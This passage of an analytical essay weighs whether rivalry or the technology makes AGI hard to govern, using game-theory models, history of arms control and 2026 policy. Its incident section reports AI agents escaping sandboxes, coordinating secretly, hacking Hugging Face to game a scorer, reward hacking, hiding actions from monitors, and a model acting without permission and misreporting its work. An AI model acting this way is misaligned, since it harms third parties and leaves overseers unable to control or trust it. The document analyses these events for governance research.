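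Whether this is worthwhile depends on the lag and the hazard. With the growth and discount rates from the earlier example, pacing is worth ten times a firm's current yearly profit. At a 10 per cent hazard, Fudenberg and Koh's formula makes cheating worth 6.7 plus the lag in years. Cheating therefore pays if the lag is longer than about 3.3 years. The same formula gives these limits for other hazards:

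| Yearly hazard | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| 6% | 8 months |
| 8% | 2 years |
| 10% | 3 years 4 months |
| 15% | 8 years |

When the danger is below 5 per cent, the firms cannot sustain pacing however short the lag. At 20 per cent or above, they can sustain it however long the lag, because cheating is too dangerous even for a firm that expects to get away with it. In between, restraint collapses if the lag is long enough, even though both firms would be better off if both held back. The longer lag changes only when each firm learns what the other is doing, not the danger or the firms' motives.

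Most of these limits look generous, but they come from invented growth rates. In the model, an undeployed system also earns nothing and harms nobody. A real company might use its hidden system to speed up its own research and gain a larger lead in the same time. But if the hidden system could itself cause a disaster, the company would face that danger before it earned any extra profit, which might deter it from cheating.

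Vaynman and Volpe expect breakthroughs to remain fairly visible because companies want publicity and customers. That is a good reason to expect companies to announce what they sell, but the delay before others learn of a breakthrough depends on how long a company first keeps the model to itself. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator working inside each company could shorten this delay. The evaluator could also ease the trade-off between transparency and security, because it could tell a rival that the company was keeping to the agreed speed without revealing anything else it had seen.

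In her chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger comes from a long period in which states cannot tell how close their rivals are to AGI. She thinks a faster and more transparent race might therefore be more stable. Miles Brundage argues in the next chapter that speed is itself dangerous because it leads companies to cut corners. If evaluators could make progress visible, states could have much of the clarity Kreps wants without a faster race.

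### How cheap copies add players

An agreement between two developers is of limited use if a third can soon build the same thing. The quickest way for a new developer to catch up is to steal a model's weights. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that algorithms and data are also easy to copy, share and steal.

Training a model independently costs far more, but the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls over time. Cunningham and colleagues reported that algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year. If a model needs 100,000 chips today and that rate continues, a developer could train an equally capable one in the same time with about 33,000 chips next year and 1,200 in four years, a number many more companies and governments could afford.

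Some developers also publish their models' weights. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that the best open models were about four months behind the best closed ones. If the leading companies stopped development for a year and the developers of open models did not, the open models would catch up in about four months. Catching up might take longer if the open developers had been relying on the leaders' ideas, but the leaders could not count on this. An agreement among the leaders would probably have to include the main open developers from the start.

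More players make restraint harder, even if none of them is less trustworthy than the original two. We can extend the first model in the previous section by assuming that everyone who builds a superintelligence is equally likely to finish first, and that everyone else loses as much as the winner gains. Suppose the risk of losing control is 20 per cent, a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and each rival is 90 per cent likely to hold back, independently of the others. A player with eight rivals then does better by holding back, but a player with nine does better by building, because the chance that all nine will hold back is only 39 per cent.

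Diffusion would be a problem even without rival states, since a criminal could misuse a stolen model. But easy copying would mostly benefit honest developers who trusted each other, because they could share safe models and check each other's work.

### Giving up something that has no substitute

People find it easier to give up a technology if another can do its job. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to cut production of gases that were destroying the ozone layer. People used these gases in refrigerators and spray cans, but chemical companies could develop substitutes, so nobody had to give up refrigeration.

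Emery-Xu and colleagues found no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that lacked a ready substitute. The INF Treaty fits this pattern because it banned certain ground-launched missiles, but both sides could still launch similar ones from ships and aircraft.

Nuclear non-proliferation is at most a partial exception, because the treaty allowed five powers to keep their nuclear weapons. Other states gained access to nuclear energy, and many could rely on an ally's weapons for protection. Emery-Xu and colleagues regard non-proliferation, combined with rules about use, as the only multilateral arrangement with a strong historical precedent for a technology of this kind.

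A similar arrangement for AGI would let the leading states continue developing it while others held back. Fewer states would then be building AGI, which would reduce the risk of misuse and of a crowded race. But one of the remaining developers could still lose control of its system, and this would harm the states that had held back as much as the others.

The historical finding should not carry too much weight, because few technologies have been powerful enough to test it and a substitute is often easy to identify after an agreement has succeeded. Aguirre's Tool AI is an obvious candidate to replace AGI, but a government that wanted AGI in order to dominate its rivals would find it a poor substitute.

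### Is AI worse on every count?

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025), a preliminary working paper, is much more pessimistic. It compares AI with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and concludes that AI is in a worse position on all eight dimensions considered: strategic value, the separation of civilian from military uses, verification, reputational costs, barriers to entry, substitutes, time scale, and the overlap between economic and military motives.

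Several of these dimensions result from the same fact, that people use AI throughout the economy. This makes its civilian and military uses hard to separate, causes economic and military motives to overlap, and means that inspections reveal too much. AI therefore has fewer than eight independent disadvantages. The older agreements were also less successful than the comparison implies. The Soviet Union signed the convention banning biological weapons in 1972 and then ran a huge secret programme to make them.

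Dasdan cites the war between Russia and Ukraine as evidence that competition overrides restraint. Both sides went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years, despite international talks on governing such weapons. But countries already at war have unusually strong reasons to use every weapon they can, so their behaviour is weak evidence of what the United States and China could agree on in peacetime.

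The claim about barriers to entry is the most doubtful. It is true of copying, but training a leading model still requires huge numbers of advanced chips. Most of these come from one company, TSMC in Taiwan, which depends on machines from the Dutch company ASML. Emery-Xu and colleagues count such chokepoints among the features of AI that could help governments control it. A few governments could limit who receives the chips and track where they go, much as they do with equipment for enriching uranium. In this respect, AI may be no harder to control than nuclear weapons, and it is probably easier to control than biological weapons, which a small laboratory can work on.

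Controls on new chips cannot stop someone from running a downloaded model on old chips, so Kapoor and Narayanan are right that existing models have no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium. Chips are a bottleneck mainly for training the next, more dangerous model.

The bottleneck also weakens with time. A bomb needs roughly as much enriched uranium as it did decades ago, but training a model of a given ability takes fewer chips every year. To keep the same models out of reach, an agreement that allowed training runs on up to 100,000 chips this year might have to lower its limit to 1,200 in four years. Inspectors would then have to visit many smaller data centres. The owners of these centres use them for ordinary work and have more secrets unrelated to AGI to protect.

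## Applying the distinction to laboratory incidents and pauses

OpenAI twice halted part of its most advanced training in 2026, although no agreement with a rival obliged it to. Its AI agents had escaped from test environments, and in July a group of them had broken into another company's servers. In February, Anthropic had loosened its promise to pause, and in September its head, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. Either rivalry or the technology could explain each of these events, so we need to ask what we would expect to see under each explanation.

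### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. It ran them as agents, each in a sandbox, which is an isolated virtual computer. The tasks came from a test called ExploitGym, and some were probably impossible. Many agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. From 8 July some of them gained access to the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

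Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, went to OpenAI to examine what the agents had done. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had improvised, and that about 700 joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be looking for clues about the automatic scorer so that they could fool it. They believed it would check how they had got their answers, but it did not, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

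If haste was to blame, we should find precautions that OpenAI knew about but did not take. One was monitoring chains of thought, which the company already did for many of its agents but not in these evaluations. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI had improved its monitoring after learning what to look for.

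Staff also missed warnings. One team saw an agent using a message board in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) recounts that a security tool raised an alarm on 27 June, and that the staff on call traced it to agents in an ExploitGym run but decided they did not need to stop the run. In early July the agents' activity crashed a shared server. OpenAI fixed the flaws it had found and restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July, the day before the agents got out.

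The agents also got past precautions in ways that OpenAI did not anticipate, which is what we would expect if the technology was to blame. They exploited flaws in the sandbox's supporting software that nobody had known about. They cooperated without being told to, and OpenAI thinks they learned to do this from other training in which it let agents work together. OpenAI's training had also rewarded cheating without anyone noticing. One agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original, but it broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a high score.

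A developer with no competitors would face the same problems in training. OpenAI explains in its technical report that it is hard to ensure that every task can be solved as intended when there are so many training tasks. It adds that an ingenious shortcut is sometimes what a user wants. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. More time would have helped OpenAI find and remove impossible tasks, but its models would still encounter impossible tasks in ordinary use.

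A laboratory may also leave out a precaution for reasons other than beating a rival. OpenAI deliberately switched off some safeguards to measure the most its models could do, which a developer with no rivals would also want to know. The gaps in monitoring are harder to excuse, because monitoring need not make a model less capable. But OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on work it considered riskier, which looks like misplaced confidence. The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so no launch date depended on its results.

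The outside investigators did not examine why nobody heeded the warnings, because their scope did not include OpenAI's handling of the incident. Alabama's attorney general has since sent the company a subpoena, which might uncover messages showing whether anyone was rushing to keep up with a competitor.

A second escape happened after OpenAI had tightened its security. On 20 September, a research model in training that was supposed to be offline reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that monitors raised the alarm after 15 minutes and that the run stopped about two and a half hours later. In July, OpenAI took 11 days from the first internet access to notice the first escape. Better precautions therefore made the second escape much shorter but did not prevent it.

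OpenAI then told teams of agents to attack its defences. They found more unknown flaws, escaped from sandboxes and reached the internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the flaws and said it had found no easy way for agents to reach the internet undetected by its monitors. But METR and Redwood Research announced on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has repaired this, though The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) notes that the reviewers had not verified the repairs.

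A more careful company would probably have stopped the July attack before it reached Hugging Face, but its agents would still have tried to break out. The incident therefore resembles the invented world in which most disasters need both a system that is hard to control and a developer that is not careful enough. Rivalry may have made OpenAI less careful, but the published evidence for overconfidence and poor communication is much more direct than the evidence for rivalry.

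### OpenAI's pauses and the shelved model

OpenAI's restraint after the break-in came in several steps:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 18 August | Announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release |
| 28 August | Restarted its largest planned training run, which it had kept on hold for longer |
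| 3 September | Released GPT-6 Astra |
| 20 September | Stopped the run in which a model had escaped, and began an 11-day pause in training its most capable models |
| 28 September | Said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October |
| 1 October | Resumed training |

In a strict prisoner's dilemma, a company that slows down alone gets the worst result. OpenAI slowed down without any promise that Anthropic would do the same. Days earlier, Anthropic had said it would not need to pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

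But the pause may have been too small to contradict the prisoner's dilemma. Fortune (2026) reports that smaller-scale training, other research and product work continued. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of racing and pacing, with the growth rates used earlier, a firm that stops completely for two weeks ends up with profits about 1.5 per cent lower than if it had raced. Stopping is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of losing everything by more than 1.5 percentage points. Stopping for a whole year would lower later profits by about a third, so it would have to reduce that chance by far more. The growth rates are invented, but a company could plausibly gain from a short pause and lose heavily from a long one.

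Part of the work was also repair. The agents had gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own systems and read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. Any company would shut down a compromised network to rebuild it, whatever its competitors were doing. But OpenAI went further. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that OpenAI now requires stronger evidence throughout training that a model behaves as intended, and estimates that the company's new monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

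Fear of lawsuits or new laws could explain this too. In July, members of Congress had introduced an "AI Kill Switch Act", which would require companies to be able to shut down their models, according to an article on Rep. Ted Lieu's website. Alabama's subpoena arrived about a week after OpenAI announced the first pause, but the company's lawyers could surely have foreseen something like it.

OpenAI also had to protect its reputation, above all among its own staff. Several of its senior safety people had recently left, and Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom told Axios that more researchers would have left without a pause. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public, though investors might have wanted either more caution or a faster launch.

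OpenAI may have shelved the model because it was not good enough to sell. GPT-6.1 Astra was supposed to carry out long tasks with little supervision, but in tests it sometimes acted without permission and misreported what it had done. Customers would probably not want to leave such an agent alone with their files, so even a company with no competitors would have the same reason to keep it back. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying there was "a trade-off" in this area. The new model was less inclined to give up on difficult tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. Persistence had also helped cause the July break-in, so this looks like a problem with the technology that was also bad for sales.

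Poor quality cannot explain why OpenAI paused training, however, since no customer was using the unfinished models. Lawsuits and resignations could explain both the pauses and the shelving. If these pressures made caution more profitable, OpenAI was in a harmony game, at least for pauses of a few weeks, and we learn little about what it would do if caution were expensive. Freedman expects the length and thoroughness of such efforts to depend on market pressures, which come from rivalry, and on how hard it is for companies to verify alignment internally, which depends mostly on the technology.

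### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules about the safeguards its models need, used to include a commitment to pause training if models became too capable for the company to control. Anthropic withdrew this commitment in February 2026. Semafor reported at the time, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes part of Anthropic's explanation, which was about what would happen "if one AI developer paused development to implement safety measures".

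If Anthropic had been thinking only about the technology, a competitor's progress would have made no difference, because a model is no easier to control when a rival has a similar one. The new condition is therefore good evidence that the company thinks it could lose something important by pausing alone. Its position resembles the race between unequal states in the model by Roussel and colleagues, in which a state that is well ahead can pause without serious loss, but one with a close rival may not be able to.

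Anthropic's policy is weaker evidence of a social dilemma, because the company might not want a joint pause either. A company that wanted to keep growing could use its competitors as an excuse, and outsiders can't easily check whether a lead is significant. Anthropic may also think it is safer than its rivals and so does more good by staying ahead, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". In that case, better evidence about whose models are safest might change its policy without any agreement to slow down.

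Whatever the motive, the condition would work badly as a rule for the whole industry. Only one company at a time can have a significant lead over all the others, so at most one would have to pause. None would have to pause in a close race, when each has the strongest reason to cut corners. A promise to pause if the others do would avoid this problem, but someone would have to verify that the others had paused.

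OpenAI's first pause came six months after the policy change. It shows that a leading developer can stop some work for two weeks on its own and still release its next model soon afterwards. Anthropic could reply that a developer would need far longer than two weeks if it could not control its models.

### Calls to pace the frontier

By September, Anthropic was openly asking for joint restraint. Employees of AI companies had published a letter in July, and by 19 August all the leading companies had signed one called "Pacing the Frontier", according to Axios. On 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which the news agency ANI summarised in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*. Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate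 worldwide. Anthropic committed on its own to accepting the evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

We would expect companies in a stag hunt to behave this way, saying they would slow down together and starting with a measure that would show each of them what the others are doing. Slowing down itself still depends on coordination.

However, companies in a prisoner's dilemma might make the same speeches, because they too would gain from a joint slowdown. We could learn which game they were in only by seeing what each company did after the others had slowed down. The promise to admit evaluators is slightly better evidence than the speeches, because a company that planned to cheat would not want to be inspected. But a company could easily make that promise and then keep the evaluators out, or give them too little access to detect cheating.

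Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and said that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety concerns, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*. If he thinks each company can manage the danger by itself, he disagrees with Amodei about the facts, and a promise from Anthropic to slow down would not change his mind.

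President Trump refused more bluntly. He said in mid-September that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to Axios' *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs*. At the end of the month he vowed never to "stifle" AI.

He may think the danger is small, or at least manageable, as his remark about guardrails suggests. Or he may accept that it is serious but expect China to go on regardless, which would fit his belief that there is no second place. In the first case he would need better evidence of the danger, and in the second, assurance about China. It is unclear from his public statements which view he holds, and he may well hold both.

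The companies may therefore be in something like a stag hunt with each other while disagreeing with the president about the facts. A company can still slow down by itself despite his refusal, as OpenAI did when it delayed Astra after telling the administration it would. But if several companies agreed to slow down for a year, no government would enforce the agreement, and a single company that shared Zuckerberg's view could make the others doubt that the agreement was worth keeping.

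### No world without rivals

All these events happened in an industry where several companies were racing. We can't tell how much rivalry contributed to the break-in, because there is no developer with the same models and no competitors that we could watch run the same evaluation.

Comparing companies doesn't solve the problem. Anthropic and Meta have both said that their models also hacked real systems during testing. This suggests a common cause, but it could be either the type of technology or the market, since the three companies share both. Comparing OpenAI before and after its pauses is not much better, because stricter rules, more monitoring and a great deal of public attention all came at once, and it still had rivals.

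We also see a biased selection of decisions. Companies announce their pauses, but they rarely announce that they considered a pause and rejected it because a competitor was too close. If rivalry does most of its harm by preventing pauses, we will underestimate it by studying only the pauses that happened. Similarly, the evidence about control leaves out escapes that nobody detected.

METR has called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. According to The Decoder, investigators would examine whether the misbehaviour came from particular training runs and whether the developer's planned remedies would work. We would learn a good deal about the technology this way, but to learn about rivalry, investigators would also have to ask managers what they had feared losing if they stopped.

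### What experts expected

Experts can at least say how dangerous they think the competition is. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports how 272 experts rated 24 risks over the next five years. The ratings come from a three-round Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then revise their answers. The study took place in late 2025, before any of the events above.

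The experts rated severity from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), where catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion of damage. If organisations and governments carried on as usual, competitive dynamics tied for first place:

| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9% to 26.4% |
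| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0% to 21.6% |

The experts also considered a scenario in which people take practical measures against the risks. They still gave five of the risks more than a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, including dangerous capabilities but not competitive dynamics. On these estimates, the measures cut the risk from competition by at least 40 per cent and the risk from dangerous capabilities by at most 53 per cent. The two reductions could therefore be the same size, so the estimates don't show that competition is the easier problem to solve.

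The two risks also don't correspond neatly to rivalry and the technology. "Dangerous capabilities" includes both what criminals might do with AI and what AI might do by itself. Saeri and colleagues define competitive dynamics as a race that makes developers more likely to release unsafe systems, so a catastrophe caused by the race would usually involve a dangerous system too. An expert who imagined a rushed laboratory losing control of its model could reasonably have counted it under both risks.

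## What each diagnosis implies for policy

A government that accepts that competition and dangerous capabilities are both serious risks may still not know how to respond. It could pay for inspectors, fine careless developers, fund research on controlling AGI, or prepare hospitals for cyberattacks. Each of these measures removes a different obstacle, so the right choice depends on which obstacle makes AGI hard to govern.

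### Matching remedies to causes

| Cause | Remedy | When the remedy fails |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Enforcement, which makes cheating cost more than it gains | Nobody can punish the cheat in time |
| Stag hunt | Verification and other forms of assurance | One side thinks the danger is small |
| Harm to outsiders | Liability or regulation | The harm exceeds what developers can pay, or regulators cannot recognise a dangerous model |
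| Intrinsic difficulty | Safety research, better tests, staged release, resilience | The first serious mistake is irreversible |
| Compliance that rivals cannot see | Tools that reveal compliance and little else | Rivals do not trust the tools |

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) distinguishes verification, which tells each side what the other is doing, from enforcement, which changes the payoffs. Suppose a company in a prisoner's dilemma gains 1 by skipping its tests. To deter it, the fine must be more than 2 if inspectors catch half of all violations, and more than 10 if they catch only one in ten.

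Fines of the right size may not exist for AGI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum found few concrete proposals for enforcement, and suggest severe economic sanctions as a starting point. But sanctions would come too late against a state that already had a superintelligence. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore ask whether other states could discover a violation and stop it before the violator gained a decisive lead. If building the forbidden system takes 12 months, discovering it takes three and stopping it takes four, other states can stop it with five months to spare. If better algorithms cut the building time to six months, the agreement fails because they would stop it a month too late.

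Katzke and Futerman doubt that any realistic commitment between states could outweigh the stakes when a state thinks its survival is at risk. If they are right, a prisoner's dilemma over national survival would be almost impossible to resolve. A stag hunt over the same stakes is much easier to resolve, because inspectors only have to show each state that the other is holding back.

When the harm falls on outsiders, liability can make developers pay for it, unless the harm is more than they can afford. Suppose a company worth $200 billion takes a 1 per cent risk of a disaster that would cost $10 trillion. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the company cannot lose more than it has, so its expected loss is only $2 billion. In such cases, a government would need rules that apply before the disaster and a regulator able to tell which models to forbid.

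Better tests and staged release are both remedies for difficulties intrinsic to the technology. Suppose a model has a fault that appears once in 10,000 uses. A developer that tries the model 1,000 times has about a 10 per cent chance of seeing the fault. If it then releases the model to a small group of customers who use it 50,000 times, the chance that the fault appears rises above 99 per cent. Staged release helps only if people can notice and survive the first failure.

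Technical research would also leave some dangers in place. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five ways AI could cause a catastrophe, and better alignment would directly prevent only one, a takeover by AI with the wrong goals. The others include a war to stop a rival from getting AGI and a series of disruptions that societies could not withstand. Legislatures and other institutions would have to deal with much of this, and they cannot work much faster just because machine learning advances faster.

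Better tools can help where rivals would keep an agreement but cannot see whether others are keeping it. Besides meters on chips, Emery-Xu and colleagues discuss digital keys that several governments would each have to supply before a large training run could start, much as launching a nuclear weapon can require two people. Each government would have to examine the key system closely enough to trust it, and might learn how to break it in the process.

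### Mistaking a stag hunt for a prisoner's dilemma

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that superintelligence would give a decisive economic and military advantage, and that the survival of the free world was at stake in the race with China. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reconstruct this kind of argument as a prisoner's dilemma and then revise its payoffs in three steps. The last column of the table below follows from their numbers.

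| | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone | How sure a state must be that its rival will hold back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | No level of trust is enough |
| After adding the dangers of a joint race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | No level of trust is enough |
| After doubting the decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Completely sure |
| After adding the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | More than one-third |

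When all sides race, haste leaves less time to prevent each kind of catastrophe, which makes the race worse for all of them. AI might also help a state find its enemy's nuclear submarines and missiles, which would make a surprise attack more tempting. Even a false belief that a rival had this ability could lead a state to keep its nuclear forces ready to launch at very short notice.

A state has less to gain from racing alone because being first may not be enough. It might need to be many generations ahead to dominate its rivals, and spies could steal its model before it got there. Rapid self-improvement could produce such a lead, but it would also make loss of control more likely, and no state would have the advantage if control were lost.

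Finally, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise the payoff for mutual restraint because states that cooperate can share safety research and are less likely to go to war. The conclusion depends heavily on this step, since without it a state with any doubt about its rival should still race. They warn against relying much on the numbers beyond their order, but a reader who expects little from cooperation could reject this last change and stop at the third row.

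However, their case may be stronger than their table suggests. They count the dangers of haste only when both states race, although a state racing alone could also lose control of its system. If this risk lowered the payoff for racing alone from 3 to 2.5, a state that was more than two-thirds sure its rival would hold back should do the same, even if cooperation brought no extra benefits. Crossing the danger threshold in the earlier models has the same effect.

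The mistake matters because assuming that a race is inevitable can start one. Suppose the last row is correct and China is 60 per cent likely to hold back if the United States does. The United States then gets an average payoff of 3 by holding back. If it instead starts a race because it assumes one is inevitable, China races too and both get 1. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in 2025 that the two countries were not really racing to AGI, because governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced models, researchers still moved between countries, and many leading models were open for anyone to download. An American programme to win a race could therefore have started one.

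They take no position on what a state should do if it is certain that its rival will race whatever happens, which is the case where Aschenbrenner's argument is hardest to answer. The opposite misdiagnosis is also dangerous. If the technology poses little danger and the game really is a prisoner's dilemma, a state that relies on trust may end up with the lowest payoff, 0.

### Pausing without a plan

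A pause gives developers more time, but they still have to learn how to control AGI. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, want the world to be able to halt dangerous AI development, possibly for decades. Both work on the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares also work. Barnett and Scher admit a halt is "not a complete strategy" and mostly leave open how development would resume, though they mention a single international project like the physics laboratory CERN.

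They consider gaining time the first major hurdle. That is reasonable, since a plan for a pause is useless if the pause never happens. But some planning has to happen before the pause begins. Suppose researchers need 300 person-years to develop a reliable test for deceptive models. Fifty researchers would finish only a third of the work during a two-year pause. To finish it, governments would need 150 researchers from the first day, and training them takes years.

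A badly designed pause could also end with a dangerous jump in capabilities. If it stopped large training runs but algorithms kept becoming three times as efficient each year, developers could get nine times as much from the same chips after two years. They might then skip straight to a far more powerful model, without the intermediate ones whose smaller failures could have served as warnings.

The parties also need to agree in advance on what evidence would end the pause. Otherwise one government may decide after a year that its methods are good enough while another disagrees, and each may suspect the other of looking for an excuse. It would help to answer one of Barnett and Scher's research questions, which asks what safety plan would let a project either build aligned AI or safely notice that its approach was too dangerous.

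### Funding safety methods that nobody adopts

Competitors may ignore a laboratory's published safety method, even if it is excellent. Researchers call the extra cost of building AI safely a "safety tax". Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a state with little computing power and serious security problems to be especially unwilling to pay it.

Suppose a monitoring method would cost a company 5, because customers would move to cheaper rivals, but would lower expected losses by 1 for the company and 20 for the public. The company will not adopt it. If a foundation pays researchers to make the method twice as effective, the company would save 2, which is still less than the 5 it would lose. If the researchers instead reduce the method's cost to 0.5, the company will adopt it without any law. Money for making a method cheaper may therefore prevent more harm than money for making it more effective.

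A law requiring every company to use the method could also solve the problem. No company could then undercut its rivals by leaving the method out, so each could pass more of the cost on to its customers. The research would still be useful, since a regulator can only require methods that exist. But someone has to persuade legislators to pass the law, and it has to cover the competitors who matter. A law that binds only American companies would not affect a Chinese developer that has no reason to use the method.

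Some methods don't need outside funding. For example, OpenAI shelved a model that acted without permission and misreported its work, and customers would probably pay for a method that fixed this. Funders can do the most good by supporting methods that protect people who aren't paying for the product.

### Laws and accords in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act mainly addresses harm to outsiders. Since August 2025 it has required companies to document the general-purpose models they sell in Europe. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more. A company with a turnover of €30 billion could be fined €900 million, which is enough to affect its decisions.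 Because the rules apply to every company that sells in Europe, they reduce the competitive disadvantage of being careful. The rules have less effect on a model that an American laboratory uses only internally.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The fines are $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, which would hardly deter a company that expected to earn billions by cheating. The law may do more by giving the public and rival companies information they would otherwise lack.

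The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. Its internal controls and outside audits address how hard it is to know what a model will do. They could also reassure the companies about one another, but the accord has no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains. A company therefore cannot tell whether a rival passed a strict audit or an easy one. Common standards could solve this, and the companies promised to meet regularly to agree on them. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* reports that the document also leaves room for governments to turn its measures into law later.

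Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes a voluntary scheme, which Trump ordered in June, for US officials to examine leading models before release. In October he also created a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy. It has 120 days, until about the beginning of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities.

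The US and Chinese presidents have agreed on a dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, Stan (2026) reported in September in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. The White House expected the two sides to meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Before the November summit in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would aim to prevent misunderstandings and share good practices for testing advanced models, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

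Quick warnings and shared testing practices are remedies for a stag hunt. If an American AI agent escaped and attacked a Chinese power station, a quick warning might stop China from mistaking the attack for a deliberate one. Shared testing practices might also help both countries reach the same estimate of the danger.

After the summit on 19 November, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) also cites China's state news agency, which reported that Xi had called for the two countries to keep AI under human control. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement appears in no written statement from the talks. Neither country could easily check whether the other was following it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic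 Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions humans must make, commanders under pressure might come to rely on a machine's recommendations. They would then be involved in the decisions, as agreed, without really making them.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Problem it mainly addresses |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models | In force, with fines | Harm to outsiders |
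| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Harm to outsiders and lack of information |
| White House accord | Signed, but voluntary | Intrinsic difficulty, with some assurance between companies |
| US–China dialogue | Agreed, without binding limits | Lack of assurance between states |

None of these measures limits how fast anyone may develop AGI. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", VOA reports. His policy therefore leaves room for assurance between the two countries but hardly any for an international body that could punish cheating. The dialogue is a sensible beginning if the two countries are in a stag hunt, but it will probably not restrain either of them if they are in a prisoner's dilemma.

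### Stronger proposals

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025), proposes deterring a race by threatening sabotage. A state that came close to superintelligence would face covert sabotage or cyberattacks on its data centres, and missiles as a last resort. The idea resembles nuclear deterrence and needs no treaty. In the first row of the table on racing, a state gets 4 by racing alone and 3 if both hold back. If successful sabotage would reduce the 4 to 1, the state should hold back when the chance of success is above one-third.

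Deterrence requires each state to be able to see what the other is building and stop it in time. Barnett and Scher point out that security would have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough to let in a rival power. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum fear that better security would eventually leave missiles as the only option. A state might then attack a data centre because it wrongly believed that its rival was training a forbidden model there. They also expect deterrence to weaken as developers learn to train powerful models without huge data centres. They are unsure whether states should try deterrence, though it might provide time for safety research.

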